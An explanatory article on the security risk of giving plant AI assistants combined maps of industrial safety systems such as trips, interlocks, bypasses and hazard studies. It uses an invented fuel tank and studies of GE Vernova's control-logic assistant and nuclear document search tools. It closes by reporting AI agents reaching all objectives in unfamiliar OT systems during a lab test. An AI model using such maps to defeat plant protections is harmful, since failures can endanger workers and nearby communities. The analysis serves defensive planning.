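# Risks of giving AI assistants full maps of the safety systems they help protect

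## What a safety system is and what a full map of it contains

Power stations, chemical works, refineries and fuel depots run processes that can kill people if they fail. A safety system is the equipment and logic that bring such a process to a safe state when something goes wrong. Engineers document in detail what triggers these systems, how they are wired and how much time they leave. Some sites have begun to give plant assistants access to these documents. Plant assistants are AI systems, based on a language model, that answer staff questions from a site's own records. An assistant with access to all the documents has a full map, which is a combined record of the site's interlocks, trip points, margins, connections and known weaknesses. The map is useful to the people who maintain the safety systems but would also be useful to someone trying to defeat them.

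The computers, controllers and networks that run physical processes go by the name operational technology, or OT, which sets them apart from office IT.

### Layers of protection

Normal control keeps a process running from minute to minute. Sensors measure level, temperature or pressure, a controller compares the readings with target values, and valves and pumps respond. According to *Functional safety*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), designers normally build these systems for flexible operation and maximum production rather than to prevent accidents, yet their failure often leads to accidents. In its guidance on control systems, HSE does not let a site claim that normal control fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running.

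When a reading drifts out of its normal range, an alarm alerts the operator but does not correct the problem. The operator has to notice the alarm, work out the cause, choose a response and carry it out while the process can still be brought back under control. HSE puts the typical chance that the operator fails to take the right action at one in ten, and allows one in a hundred only where a site has taken exceptional care over alarm design, instructions and training.

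A trip is an automatic protective shutdown that should act if the operator does not act in time. The trip point is the reading at which it acts. A safety instrumented system usually carries out the trip. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, divides the typical safety function into sensors, a logic solver and final control elements. The logic solver compares the sensor's reading with the trip point and, once the reading crosses it, drives the final element (a valve, say) to its safe position. Good designs also fail safe, so a valve that loses power or signal closes by itself. A trip may go unused for years, and a fault in it can go unnoticed all that time, so sites run proof tests, which exercise the trip from sensor to valve.

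An interlock is a rule built into equipment that blocks an action or forces a shutdown under stated conditions. HSE uses the word only for rules that stop an operator or controller from doing something hazardous, and treats trips, which force a shutdown, separately. A blocking interlock releases as soon as its condition clears, but a trip should normally stay tripped until a person resets it.

Physical devices work without any of these electronics. A relief valve opens when pressure lifts it, and a bursting disc is a thin plate that ruptures at a chosen pressure and cannot close again. HSE's *Relief systems / vent systems* gives response times of tenths of a second to more than a second for relief valves, and milliseconds for bursting discs. Under the same guidance, a site must not isolate a relief device from the equipment it protects while that equipment is in use. Each device protects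 against only certain hazards. The pressure-vacuum valve on a storage tank's roof protects the tank from too much or too little pressure, but it does not stop someone pumping in too much fuel. In an overfill, the valve is one of the places where fuel is likely to come out, and a bund, the wall around the tank, then has to hold the spill.

Two more terms describe how well a layer protects at a given moment. The safety margin is the gap between the point where protection acts and the point where harm begins. Engineers can state it in metres or degrees, but minutes are often more useful because valves take time to close and people take time to walk to them. A bypass (HSE calls it an override) is a deliberate and usually temporary disabling of a protective function, most often for repair or testing. An input bypass makes the logic ignore a sensor, while an output bypass stops the logic from moving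 the valve. The Process Safety Leadership Group, a body of British regulators and industry, rules out output bypasses for petrol tanks in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009).

### Why the trip stands apart from normal control

The case for separation is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a tank's control fails dangerously once in eleven years, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the trip fails on one demand in ten. That failure rate for the trip is about the worst that the process industry's standard, BS EN 61511, allows. An overflow requires all three to fail at once, so if they fail independently, it happens about once in 11 × 10 × 10 = 1,100 years.

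The alarm ordinarily reads the same gauge as the control system, as the Process Safety Leadership Group expects of a tank's high-level alarm. If every control failure were a stuck gauge, each one would also disable the alarm, and the figure would fall to 110 years. If the trip used that gauge too, the figure would fall to 11 years. The numbers are rough, but they show why the group wants the overfill trip to be physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. A shared sensor is the most obvious link between layers, but HSE also lists shared power, wiring routes, maintenance procedures and personnel as possible causes of two layers failing together.

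Two accidents show the arithmetic failing in different ways. At a fuel terminal in Puerto Rico in October 2009, the float gauge in one tank stuck and the transmitters for two others were receiving no data, so the monitoring computer had no live level or fill rate for a tank that was filling. The US Chemical Safety Board, or CSB (2015), found no independent high-level alarm and no automatic overfill protection, so the only backup for the failed gauging system was operators, who had been working out tank levels by hand for decades. The tank overflowed, leading to an explosion and fires in multiple tanks. The Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield* (2011) describes a December 2005 overflow at a depot in England, where the tank had both a gauge for the staff and an independent switch meant to shut down filling automatically. The gauge stuck and the switch was inoperable.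 A drawing of Buncefield's protection would have shown two layers even though neither was working that night, so a useful map has to include the condition of the equipment as well as its design.

Safety and control systems are also somewhat less separate than they used to be. NIST notes that safety instrumented systems were historically standalone, with no network connection to the control system, but some modern designs let the two communicate or combine them in a single product. The separation rule has also only ever applied to equipment (sensors, logic, wiring and power), so the documents describing a trip can sit in the same file store as the site's other documents.

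### An invented tank

A small, invented fuel depot illustrates the terms. Its Tank 1 receives petrol by pipeline. The tank is 20 metres tall, and at the highest filling rate the petrol level rises four centimetres a minute.

| Point | Level | Time left before overflow at full rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal fill level | 19.2 m | 20 minutes |
| High-level alarm | 19.4 m | 15 minutes |
| High-level trip | 19.8 m | 5 minutes |
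| Overfill level | 20.0 m | none |

The operator should stop each delivery at 19.2 metres. If the level reaches 19.4, the gauge raises an alarm, and the operator has ten minutes before the trip at 19.8, when a separate sensor with its own logic closes the inlet valve. Tank 1's safety margin, the time between trip and overflow, is five minutes. The tank's size and filling rate come from a worked example by the Process Safety Leadership Group, which allows only five minutes between alarm and trip and two between trip and overflow. Tank 1 also has an interlock that prevents the transfer pump from starting while the inlet valve is shut.

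On a Tuesday, the sensor for the high-level trip needs a repair, and an engineer signs bypass record 14. The record lists the trip as out of service and gives the reason, the hours (08:00 to 16:00) and the engineer's name. It also sets one condition, that nobody fills Tank 1 until the bypass ends. An indicator in the control room stays lit throughout, and each shift tells the next about the bypass. These entries follow the group's list of controls, which also calls for a risk assessment beforehand and an audit process. The group's basic position is that sites should not use overrides during filling at all.

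### The five groups of OT information

In October 2025 the UK National Cyber Security Centre (2025), with partner agencies in Australia, Canada, the US, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, published guidance on the "definitive record", its term for a continually updated, accurate view of an organisation's operational technology (OT). The guidance sorts a site's information about its OT into five groups, and even a single tank has information in each.

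| Group | Examples in the guidance | At Tank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Design information | Network diagrams, asset inventories, configuration files, technical diagrams, asset locations | The 19.8-metre trip point, the logic from sensor to valve, the pump interlock, the valve's location |
| Business information | Service areas, customer locations, supplier contracts | The pipeline company's delivery contract, the customers who depend on the tank |
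| Identity and authorisation data | Credentials, personnel details, encryption keys, access lists and logs | Control-room logins, the list of engineers who may sign a bypass |
| Operational data | Sensor readings, system logs, alerts | The present level, the alarm history, the signal that bypass 14 is active |
| Cyber and safety risk assessments | HAZOP assessments, penetration-test results | The study behind the five-minute margin, a note on the sensor's past faults |

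A HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, is a structured review in which a team examines a process one part at a time and asks what could deviate, why, and with what result. The report may describe a plant's weaknesses more openly than any other document the plant owns, since its purpose is to record how things could go wrong.

A full map draws most heavily on design information, operational data and risk assessments, but a single document can fall into more than one group. Bypass record 14 contains the present state of the trip, which is operational data, and the name of someone who can authorise a bypass, which is identity information. It also relies on an assessment of what could go wrong while the trip is out of service. A site that sets its access rules by type of document would have to decide where to file the record.

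The entries also go out of date at different rates. The entry for bypass 14 is out of date by Tuesday evening, while the trip point may stay the same for the life of the tank. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, makes a similar distinction between passing measurements, such as pressures and flow rates, and engineering configuration data. It describes the configuration data, which includes logic diagrams, schematics and safety-related information, as having "enduring value" and as highly valuable to attackers.

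### Language models and what surrounds them

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to produce new text, piece by piece, in response to input. Engineers usually build in some randomness, as CISA notes, so the same question can produce differently worded answers. A model can also make plausible but false statements. Training gives a model a lot of general knowledge about storage tanks, but not the trip point of Tank 1, unless someone has trained it on the depot's own records.

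The model normally gets its knowledge of a site from the context, which is all the text it is given when it produces an answer. The context typically includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far and any records that the surrounding software has added. The model keeps none of this text after it finishes the answer, but the surrounding software may well log the conversation.

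Retrieval fetches records from a store and places them in the context. Often, software first splits the site's documents into short passages and computes a list of numbers for each, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question comes in, the software computes a list for it too, finds the passages with the closest lists and copies them into the context. Suppose an operator at the depot asks whether a delivery into Tank 1 can start at two o'clock on Tuesday. Retrieval brings up the delivery schedule and bypass record 14, and the model can answer that filling has to wait until the bypass ends at four. Without the record in its context, the model might have confidently answered yes.

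Similar wording is a weak guide to how equipment fits together, so some systems use a knowledge graph as well or instead. A knowledge graph stores items as nodes and the relations between them as links. Tank 1 would be a node linked to its level sensor. The sensor would be linked to the inlet valve it trips, and bypass 14 would be linked to the sensor it disables. To find out what currently protects the tank, software follows the links outwards from the tank and reaches the bypass, even if the bypass record never mentions overfilling. An experienced engineer could work this out from the separate documents, but it would take longer.

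A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call. The model produces a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model's context. One tool might look up the current level in Tank 1, while others might search the maintenance system or send an email. An AI agent is software that uses a model to choose and carry out a series of such actions with little human direction. What an assistant can do depends on its tools at least as much as on its model. An assistant whose only tool looks up the level can report that the tank is nearly full but cannot close the valve. The trip closes the valve, and it works the same whether or not the assistant is running. CISA and its partners advise keeping it that way, writing that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

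## How a plant assistant comes to hold the map

After a trip at a gas power plant, an engineer has to find the cause. The engineer starts from the signal that shut the turbine down, traces the control logic backwards through block diagrams, and checks the possible causes against what the sensors recorded at the time. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, write that the tracing alone can take hours and needs a senior engineer's expertise. Both work for GE Vernova, which makes turbines and their controllers, and they describe an assistant now used at two gas power plants to investigate trips and alarms. Because no two plants have the same configuration, the assistant needs the exact logic of the plant it serves as well as general knowledge of turbines.

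### From control logic to graph

A turbine controller runs tens of thousands of small operations called function blocks, typically every few tens of milliseconds. One block might compare a temperature with a limit while another runs a timer. Signals carry the output of one block to the inputs of others. Some of these signals are protective, and when one becomes true, the controller trips the turbine.

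The GE Vernova team first tried to recover this network from a 6,979-page PDF printout, the form in which engineers usually exchange it. A model that can read images listed the blocks and connections on the pages. Only about half of the connections it listed were correct, and the run took 3.1 hours on four high-end graphics processors. Nearly two-thirds of the pages were not diagrams, and the model could not follow connections that ran from one page to another. The team then asked the controls engineers where the printout came from and learned that the authoring software could export the logic as a table, with one row for each input or output of each block. Loading the table for the same controller took less than ten seconds.

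At one site, the resulting knowledge graph has 221,406 nodes and 402,240 links. It covers seven controllers, including the safety controller and those for the gas turbine, the steam turbine and the boiler that recovers heat from the gas turbine's exhaust. A laptop can build the graph in under 30 seconds.

This graph is a large part of a full map. It records which conditions can trip the plant and how the signals travel, though Fu and Gabriel mention no hazard studies, safety margins or bypass records in it. The assistant also has read-only access to operational data from the alarm server and the historian, the database of past sensor readings, but it cannot send commands to the control system.

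### How a question becomes an answer

Suppose the invented depot had such a graph and an operator asked what can close the inlet valve on Tank 1. The software would first classify the question as one of eight types. This one is a backward trace, which follows a signal back to its causes. Another type finds the path between two points. Simple rules about wording classify the clear cases, and a language model classifies the rest. If the model marks a question as unsupported, the assistant declines to answer.

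In the next step, lookup, the software matches the names in the question to items in the graph. If it finds no match, it stops and displays a message saying so. If the depot has several inlet valves with the same short name, the software prompts the operator to choose one.

Fixed code then runs the trace, so the model does not choose which links to follow. The code follows the links back from the valve to the trip logic and the level sensor, going at most ten links deep and collecting at most 150 nodes. If either limit cuts the search short, the code notes this in the result.

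Finally, the software puts the retrieved part of the graph into the model's context, and the model explains it in ordinary language. The explanation can still contain mistakes, but the operator also sees the retrieved nodes and links, which the model cannot alter. The whole process calls the model at most twice.

Fu and Gabriel made these choices for reliability. The limits on each search, for example, keep response times predictable on a single local server. The paper reports no per-user access control, so it gives no reason to think a trainee and a senior engineer would get different answers about the safety controller. It also reports no adversarial test, in which someone tries to make the assistant misbehave or reveal too much.

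### How the fixed operations compared with an agent

An earlier version of the assistant was an AI agent. The model chose what to look up in the graph, read the results and decided when to stop. Fu and Gabriel compared the two versions on 40 questions, running each question three times with the same model, graph and hardware.

| Measure | Agent | Fixed operations |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness | 85% | 94% |
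| Median response time | 14.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Response time that 95% of answers stayed within | 108.6 seconds | 12.7 seconds |
| Average text processed per question | 24,000 tokens | 1,200 tokens |
| Overlap between the nodes retrieved in repeated runs | 0.61 | 1.0 |

A token is a word or a piece of one. The overlap is the number of nodes that both runs retrieved divided by the number that at least one run retrieved, so 1.0 means that the runs retrieved the same nodes. The agent made from 0 to 31 calls to the graph, so it sometimes answered without looking anything up.

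The correctness scores deserve the least weight. Software generated the questions from templates that match the eight operations, so the fixed design was tested only on the kinds of question it was built for. All 40 questions concerned the surroundings of a single alarm. A language model graded the answers against machine-written reference answers, with no independent human review. The differences in speed and text volume do not depend on the grader, but they come from the same narrow set of questions.

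None of these figures shows that the plants run better. Site policies prevent the assistants from sending usage data to a central service, and Fu and Gabriel report no measured change in how quickly operators respond or how often the plants are available. In their one field example, a replay of a trip from October 2025, the assistant traced the trip signal to a possible mismatch between a valve's commanded and actual positions. A separate tool confirmed from archived readings that the valve had not moved. The replay shows that the assistant can find a relevant cause, but it doesn't show how long an engineer would have needed without it.

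### Nuclear plants start from documents

Staff at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, struggle with the volume of its records. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* reports that the plant's databases hold about two billion pages. Maureen Zawalick, a vice president at the plant, estimates that staff spend around 15,000 hours a year searching for documents. Investigating a problem with one valve took 181 working days. Erin Bowe, who supervises innovation there, wants a tool that can take the name of a valve and return its entire history.

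The plant's operator, Pacific Gas and Electric, bought a search assistant called Neutron Enterprise from the startup Atomic Canyon. According to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), the first users could search only public regulatory documents, and the company planned to add the plant's internal documents later that year. It installed the software without cloud access so that sensitive documents would stay on site. Oak Ridge National Laboratory later quoted the plant's project director describing a search tool that also drew on Diablo Canyon's own documentation.

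World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) quotes Atomic Canyon as saying that its assistant, Neutron, connects to a station's "licensing basis, procedures, maintenance history, and engineering records". The description does not name interlocks or trip points, but the procedures and engineering records probably contain them. The maintenance history could add information that design drawings lack, such as which parts have failed before.

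Atomic Canyon's other product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), searches the industry's shared regulatory guides, technical reports and accounts of past operating problems. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* as reporting that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools that year and that most had accepted. That figure does not measure how many plants have connected an assistant to their own records.

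Few studies have measured the benefit, but Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility, ran a small pilot, described in *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (Mercier, de Costa and colleagues, 2026). The pilot tested an assistant for the software that handles engineering work, purchasing and inventory. The assistant searched vendor manuals, company procedures and database descriptions. With nine participants, the median time to complete a task fell from 14.2 to 8.3 minutes. Seven of the nine succeeded without passing the task to an expert, compared with five before, a difference that could easily be chance. The assistant did not cover safety logic, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of quicker access to site records in general than for the value of a full map.

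The pilot also shows how a store grows. Indexing the original documents alone gave weak results. Answers improved after the team added descriptions of database tables and fields and, in some cases, sample rows from the database. Mercier and colleagues suggest that teams building other tools could reuse the enriched store. A site that follows this path has a practical reason for each addition, even if nobody plans to build a full map.

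### What a model gets wrong without plant state

A site could avoid much of the risk by giving its assistant less information, but the assistant might then give wrong answers, such as approving the two o'clock delivery into Tank 1 during bypass 14.

In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) tested this problem with commands to industrial controllers. They wrote 15 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair have the same command, such as setting a machine to a certain speed, but the machine's state makes the command safe in one and unsafe in the other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it allows the command in the safe case and denies it in the unsafe one.

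If a model sees only the command and allows it with probability q, it is right in the safe case with probability q and in the unsafe case with probability 1 − q. On average, it therefore gets q + (1 − q) = 1 answer right per pair, whatever q is. A better model would have the same limit, because the input does not contain the fact that distinguishes the two cases.

The researchers gave four small, publicly available models the command alone, then the command with the equipment's safety rules, and then both with the machine's current state. In the main test, no model got more than one of the 15 pairs right without the state, even with the rules, and the few successes came from random variation between runs. With the state, the four models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right. When the researchers swapped the states within each pair, the best model correctly reversed its answers in 14 pairs, which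 suggests that it was responding to the state values.

Ordinary accuracy can hide this failure. Given only the command, one model allowed all 50 of the study's cases and another denied them all, so neither could distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones. The model that allowed everything scored 34% and the one that denied everything scored 66%, because 33 of the cases were unsafe.

Rules helped with decisions that do not depend on state. In a separate test of 35 commands with values outside the allowed range, one model denied 8 without the rules and 32 with them. General-purpose safety filters, which received neither rules nor state, did poorly on commands that depended on interlocks. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of 28 such commands. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12, but it also flagged 26 of 49 commands that the researchers had labelled harmless.

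These scores come from a small test that the researchers built, and only one of its three systems used rules from a real controller. The state values were complete, current and clearly named, which is not always the case in a working plant. Stronger models might well do better when they have the state, but they would still face the same limit without it.

The study makes a good case for giving an assistant the facts that bear on a decision, but a much weaker one for giving it a full map. In 12 of the 15 pairs, the safe and unsafe cases differed by a single value, such as whether a door was locked or how full a tank was. The model doesn't need to receive even that value. Taukoor and colleagues note that a trusted program could check the rules against the current state instead. Their rule-checking program got all 15 pairs right, but this was guaranteed because the same rules defined the correct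 answers. At the depot, such a program could check the bypass records and tell the assistant only that filling Tank 1 is not allowed until four o'clock.

### Where the knowledge sits

How easily a site can remove knowledge it has given an assistant depends on where that knowledge is kept. It may be in the model's weights (the numbers the model learns in training), a searchable store, the context or saved conversations. Suppose the depot lowers Tank 1's trip point from 19.8 to 19.7 metres.

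| Place | To correct the trip point | To erase it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Train the model again and test whether it still gives the old value | Return to a copy of the model from before the training |
| Searchable store | Replace the record and rebuild anything that software made from it | Delete the record, the passages made from it, old versions and backups |
| Context | Fetch the new record for the next question | End the conversation, so that the software stops supplying the text |
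| Saved conversations | Find and mark the old answers | Find and delete every copy that contains the value |

Information stored in a model's weights is the hardest to change because the weights have no separate entry for each fact. Further training might teach the model to answer 19.7 without removing every trace of 19.8. But training works well for general knowledge. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) reports tests of a model on 14 past papers from the general section of the US exam for reactor operators. The model passed none before further training. After training on 3,577 practice questions with worked explanations, and with passages retrieved from government handbooks, it passed eight. The training contributed more than the retrieval.

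That section of the exam leaves out site-specific regulations and emergency procedures, so the model learned reactor theory rather than the layout of a particular plant. A depot could likewise train a model on how tanks work in general and keep Tank 1's trip point in a store. Atomic Canyon's search models fit this pattern. The company trained them on about 53 million pages of public regulatory records and, as World Nuclear News reports, released them openly. A plant that trained a model on its private records would have to protect the weights as carefully as the records.

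A store is much easier to correct, but someone has to keep it current. Fu and Gabriel rebuild their graph from a new export whenever the control logic changes, which avoids mixing old and new versions. In the Ontario pilot, outdated procedures were one cause of wrong or unhelpful answers. The pilot team first loads new documents into a test copy, asks it a fixed set of questions and updates the live store only if the answers pass. Erasing a record takes more care than correcting it, because a store that keeps old versions may still contain the 19.8-metre trip point even when every user sees 19.7.

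The model keeps none of its context after an answer, but in a long conversation the software usually supplies the earlier messages again with each new question. An operator who asked about the trip point before the change could therefore get the old figure again afterwards, even though the store holds the correct one.

Saved conversations can preserve details of the safety system even after the store is updated. If an engineer asks why Tank 1 tripped, the log may keep the trip point, the sensor involved and the engineer's remarks about what usually goes wrong with it. Those remarks may never have been in the store. Staff who want to remove the information have to know that the conversation exists. Deleting every log would remove the records of past questions and answers that engineers use to find out where an assistant fails.

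## Why gathering the knowledge in one place adds risk

Suppose the depot's schedule has petrol flowing into Tank 1 from two o'clock on Tuesday, and nobody has noticed that bypass 14 keeps the high-level trip out of service until four. The schedule is an ordinary business document, and the bypass record describes a routine repair. The study behind the tank's safety margin gives the time between the alarm and an overflow. Anyone who reads all three learns that for two hours the tank will depend on an operator answering an alarm, and roughly how long that operator will have to respond.

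The depot wants its assistant to draw this conclusion because it is a reason to postpone the delivery. An outsider with the same documents could draw it too. This is an example of aggregation risk, the danger that pieces of information reveal more together than they do separately. The UK National Cyber Security Centre says in its guidance on the definitive record that a collection of information may let attackers develop capabilities that no single piece would allow. The centre calls this hidden value "latent intelligence".

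The centre calls the definitive record a high-value target because it brings so much information together. Skilled attackers study a system before they act, and the more easily they can understand it, the more likely they are to succeed. Plant information can help them learn the background, choose what to attack, or cause an effect once they are inside. The centre's examples of information that helps them cause an effect are privileged passwords and the limits on a plant's settings, so it treats those limits as sensitive too.

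Industrial equipment stays in service for many years, so a leaked drawing is likely to remain relevant for longer than a leaked plan of an office network. An attacker could combine a drawing stolen this year with a hazard study stolen several years later.

AI models need good data, which is hard to collect from equipment spread across a site, so operators have a practical reason to bring sensor readings together. But the guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and its partners warns that centralising operational data "creates its own risk", because attackers can use it for a more targeted effect on the plant. Training a model on readings such as pressures and flow rates can also extend the life of data that would otherwise soon lose its value, because traces of the readings may stay in the model long afterwards.

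Both warnings are expert judgements, without an estimate of how much the risk grows. The agencies do not advise against gathering the knowledge, and the National Cyber Security Centre wants sites to build a definitive record, because an organisation without an overall view of its OT cannot tell which protections matter most.

### The mosaic theory

American courts have dealt with aggregation for decades under the name "mosaic theory". The US Freedom of Information Act lets people request government records, but agencies may withhold some, including on national security grounds. Agencies can use the theory to justify withholding a record that looks harmless. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, compared a piece of intelligence information to a jigsaw piece, which may help someone place other pieces even when it is "not of obvious importance in itself". The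 court quoted the passage again in a later case brought by Ryan Shapiro, who had requested the FBI's files on its own use of the theory.

Pozen (2005) explains in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* that items of little or no use alone become significant in combination because together they show how they relate. Someone who steals a box of documents still has to work out that bypass 14 disables the sensor that closes Tank 1's inlet valve, whereas a stolen knowledge graph already records that connection.

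How much a piece of information reveals depends on what its reader already knows. The Justice Department describes a medical records case in which a court reasoned that the name of a prescribed drug could be the "missing link" for someone who knew only fragments about a patient's health. Similarly, the National Cyber Security Centre says that to manage aggregation risk, the operators of an industrial plant have to know what information about it is already available and what future data-sharing arrangements may add.

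Few people dispute that information can combine in this way. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact but notes that people usually offer it as an argument. Pozen also finds it "essentially valid" but objects to how agencies have applied it, especially after the attacks of September 2001. He thinks they have made unfalsifiable claims, and that the theory is open to abuse and to being applied far too broadly. An agency can say that almost any record might reveal something when combined with others, and the person requesting the record cannot show otherwise.

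A plant could make the same mistake. If a manager locked away every document that might contribute to an attack, that would include the bypass record, which shows operators that they shouldn't fill Tank 1. The site can test the claim once it names the harmful conclusion and the facts that lead to it. The National Cyber Security Centre recommends a similar approach, in which a site identifies the information an attacker would need for each threat it considers and judges how much the attack depends on that information. The depot might then guard the margin study closely and leave the delivery schedule and the bypass record easy to reach.

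This only works for threats that someone has thought of. Fixed labels on documents also work poorly when the risk comes from combining documents, so some access rules depend on what a user has already seen. In AI research, an experiment called MosaicLeaks examines the same idea.

### One store or three

A small calculation shows how much keeping facts in separate stores can help. It assumes that a harmful conclusion needs three facts, and that a store holding any of them has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year. The 5% is illustrative and isn't based on data from real plants.

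If each store has a 5% chance of being breached in a given year, a single store holding all three facts would leak them about once in 20 years. If the facts are split among three stores whose breaches are independent, the chance that all three leak in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. That is once in 8,000 years, which is 400 times less likely.

As with the tank's layers of protection, multiplying the chances assumes that the failures are independent. But the three stores may share a login system, an administrator, a backup service or a supplier. Suppose that a fifth of each store's breaches hit all three stores at once. The yearly chance of a shared breach is then one-fifth of 5%, or 1%. The remaining breaches affect one store at a time, at about 4% a year each, and the chance of all three stores being breached separately in the same year adds less than 0.01 percentage points.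 The chance of losing all three facts is therefore about 1%, so separation makes a full leak five times less likely instead of 400 times.

The benefit of splitting the facts therefore depends mostly on the weaknesses the stores share. If the depot used four stores and a fifth of breaches still hit them all, the chance of a full leak would stay at about 1%. If it kept three stores but cut that fraction to a tenth, the chance would fall to about 0.5%.

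Separation also adds a risk, because an intruder has three stores to try instead of one. If each store has a 5% chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one of three independent stores leaks is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Separation may still be worthwhile if each fact is harmless alone, but it is a bad choice if a single document does the damage, as a HAZOP report might.

The table adds a ten-year column for facts that stay valid that long, such as a tank's height and trip point.

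| Arrangement | All three facts leak within one year | At least one fact leaks within one year | All three facts leak within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combined store | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Three independent stores | 0.0125% | 14% | 6.5% |
| Three stores, a fifth of breaches shared | 1% | 12.5% | 13% |

Over ten years, even the independent stores are only about six times better than the single one. The breaches don't have to happen in the same year, because a fact stolen in year two is still useful in year nine. The ten-year figures for separate stores are based on the assumption that everything stolen reaches the same attacker, so they are somewhat high. They also don't apply to short-lived facts such as bypass 14.

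The comparison assumes that all the stores are equally well protected, which may make the combined store look worse than it is. A site that cannot protect three stores properly may be safer with one. The UK National Cyber Security Centre accepts that some OT environments cannot support adequate security controls. It says it may then be appropriate to keep the information in office IT systems that can, with extra oversight of what leaves the plant network. If the depot could protect a single store well enough to cut its yearly chance of a breach to 1%, a full leak would be as likely as with the three partly linked stores, and a partial leak would be much less likely.

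A plant assistant complicates the choice because it can link stores that are otherwise separate. Suppose the depot keeps its schedule, bypass records and hazard studies in three systems with different administrators, then gives the assistant one account that can read them all. Anyone who takes over that account can read all three, so a larger share of breaches would expose them together, even though the documents are still stored separately.

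### Documents that already exist

The National Cyber Security Centre expects that much of the information for a definitive record already exists in configuration files, design documents and monitoring tools. This partly supports an objection a plant manager might raise, that the assistant adds no new risk because the documents were already on site.

Gathering the documents still reduces the work needed to use them. GE Vernova's assistant can complete traces in seconds that could take a senior engineer hours, and an intruder with the same access would save the same amount of time.

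A good record is also more accurate than the documents that went into it. Plants change over the years, so old drawings often don't match the equipment. The centre advises sites to check each source for completeness, compare it with the others, ask engineers whether it matches the plant, and investigate any conflict until the record shows the system "as is". A thief who stole the finished record would not have to work out which drawings were current, as they might with a folder of loose ones.

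Some of the map's contents may never have been written down before. Where a site has made changes without recording them, the centre suggests asking the staff who remember. Recording what they know is good practice, since people retire and forget, but it also means that an outsider could copy a file containing information previously available only from staff.

The original documents usually remain in place. If the depot adds a combined store to its three independent ones, the yearly chance that at least one store leaks rises from 14% to 18.5%, and the chance that all three facts leak rises from 0.0125% to just over 5%.

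The objection is much stronger at a site that already keeps everything on one file server that most of the company can read. An assistant there mainly makes the documents quicker to search. Restricting access to the server would reduce the risk more than limiting the assistant alone.

### Secrecy as a defence

Security engineers have long distrusted protection that depends on keeping a design secret. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained everything except the key. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder proposed a similar rule for computer systems, which they called "open design". They argued that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works. By that standard, a depot is not safe enough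 if its safety depends on nobody knowing its trip points.

This is the right rule for designing the protection itself. A relief valve opens at its set pressure no matter who knows that pressure, and a site should choose protections that would still work if its drawings became public.

A full map could still be harmful. The designer of a cipher can publish it because its security depends on the key, which users can change after a leak. The depot can change a stolen password in minutes, but it can't readily change the height of Tank 1 or the route of its pipes. The trip itself has nothing equivalent to a key. Its designers were mostly guarding against worn parts and human error, and the estimate of one overflow in 1,100 years assumes that three failures coincide by chance, so it doesn't apply to deliberate acts.

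A map also includes weaknesses that the site has found but not yet repaired, such as a sensor with a history of faults. Keeping these weaknesses private gives the site time to repair them, but the repairs are still necessary. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for open design but probably would not have objected to this secrecy, because their paper also sets out the rule of least privilege, under which each user or program gets only the access its task requires.

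Intruders have targeted a safety system in at least one well-documented case. US prosecutors accuse Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at an institute affiliated with Russia's defence ministry, and unnamed others of hacking a refinery outside the United States in 2017 with malware known as Triton. According to the Justice Department, they designed the malware to stop the refinery's safety systems from functioning, which would have let them cause damage and injury (TechTarget, *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks*). The safety systems triggered an automatic emergency shutdown, according to the indictment as reported by Fortune (2022). The department also alleges failed attempts against US companies in 2018. The US Treasury had already imposed sanctions on a Russian government research institute over the malware (RFE/RL, *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution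 Tied to Malware*).

The shutdown supports the case for protection that works even after intruders get inside, although one fortunate outcome cannot show how reliable such protection is. The incident also shows that a safety system can itself be a target. It is weaker evidence for the danger of full maps, because it happened years before plants had assistants that could hold one.

### AI agents in unfamiliar plants

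If an AI agent can find its own way around a plant, keeping the map from an attacker may achieve little. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models met every objective when the consultancy Booz Allen tested them on unfamiliar industrial systems in an isolated laboratory. Security experts interviewed by Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, say the expertise and effort needed to attack operational technology (OT) used to discourage many hackers, and that AI is lowering that barrier while also giving defenders new tools.

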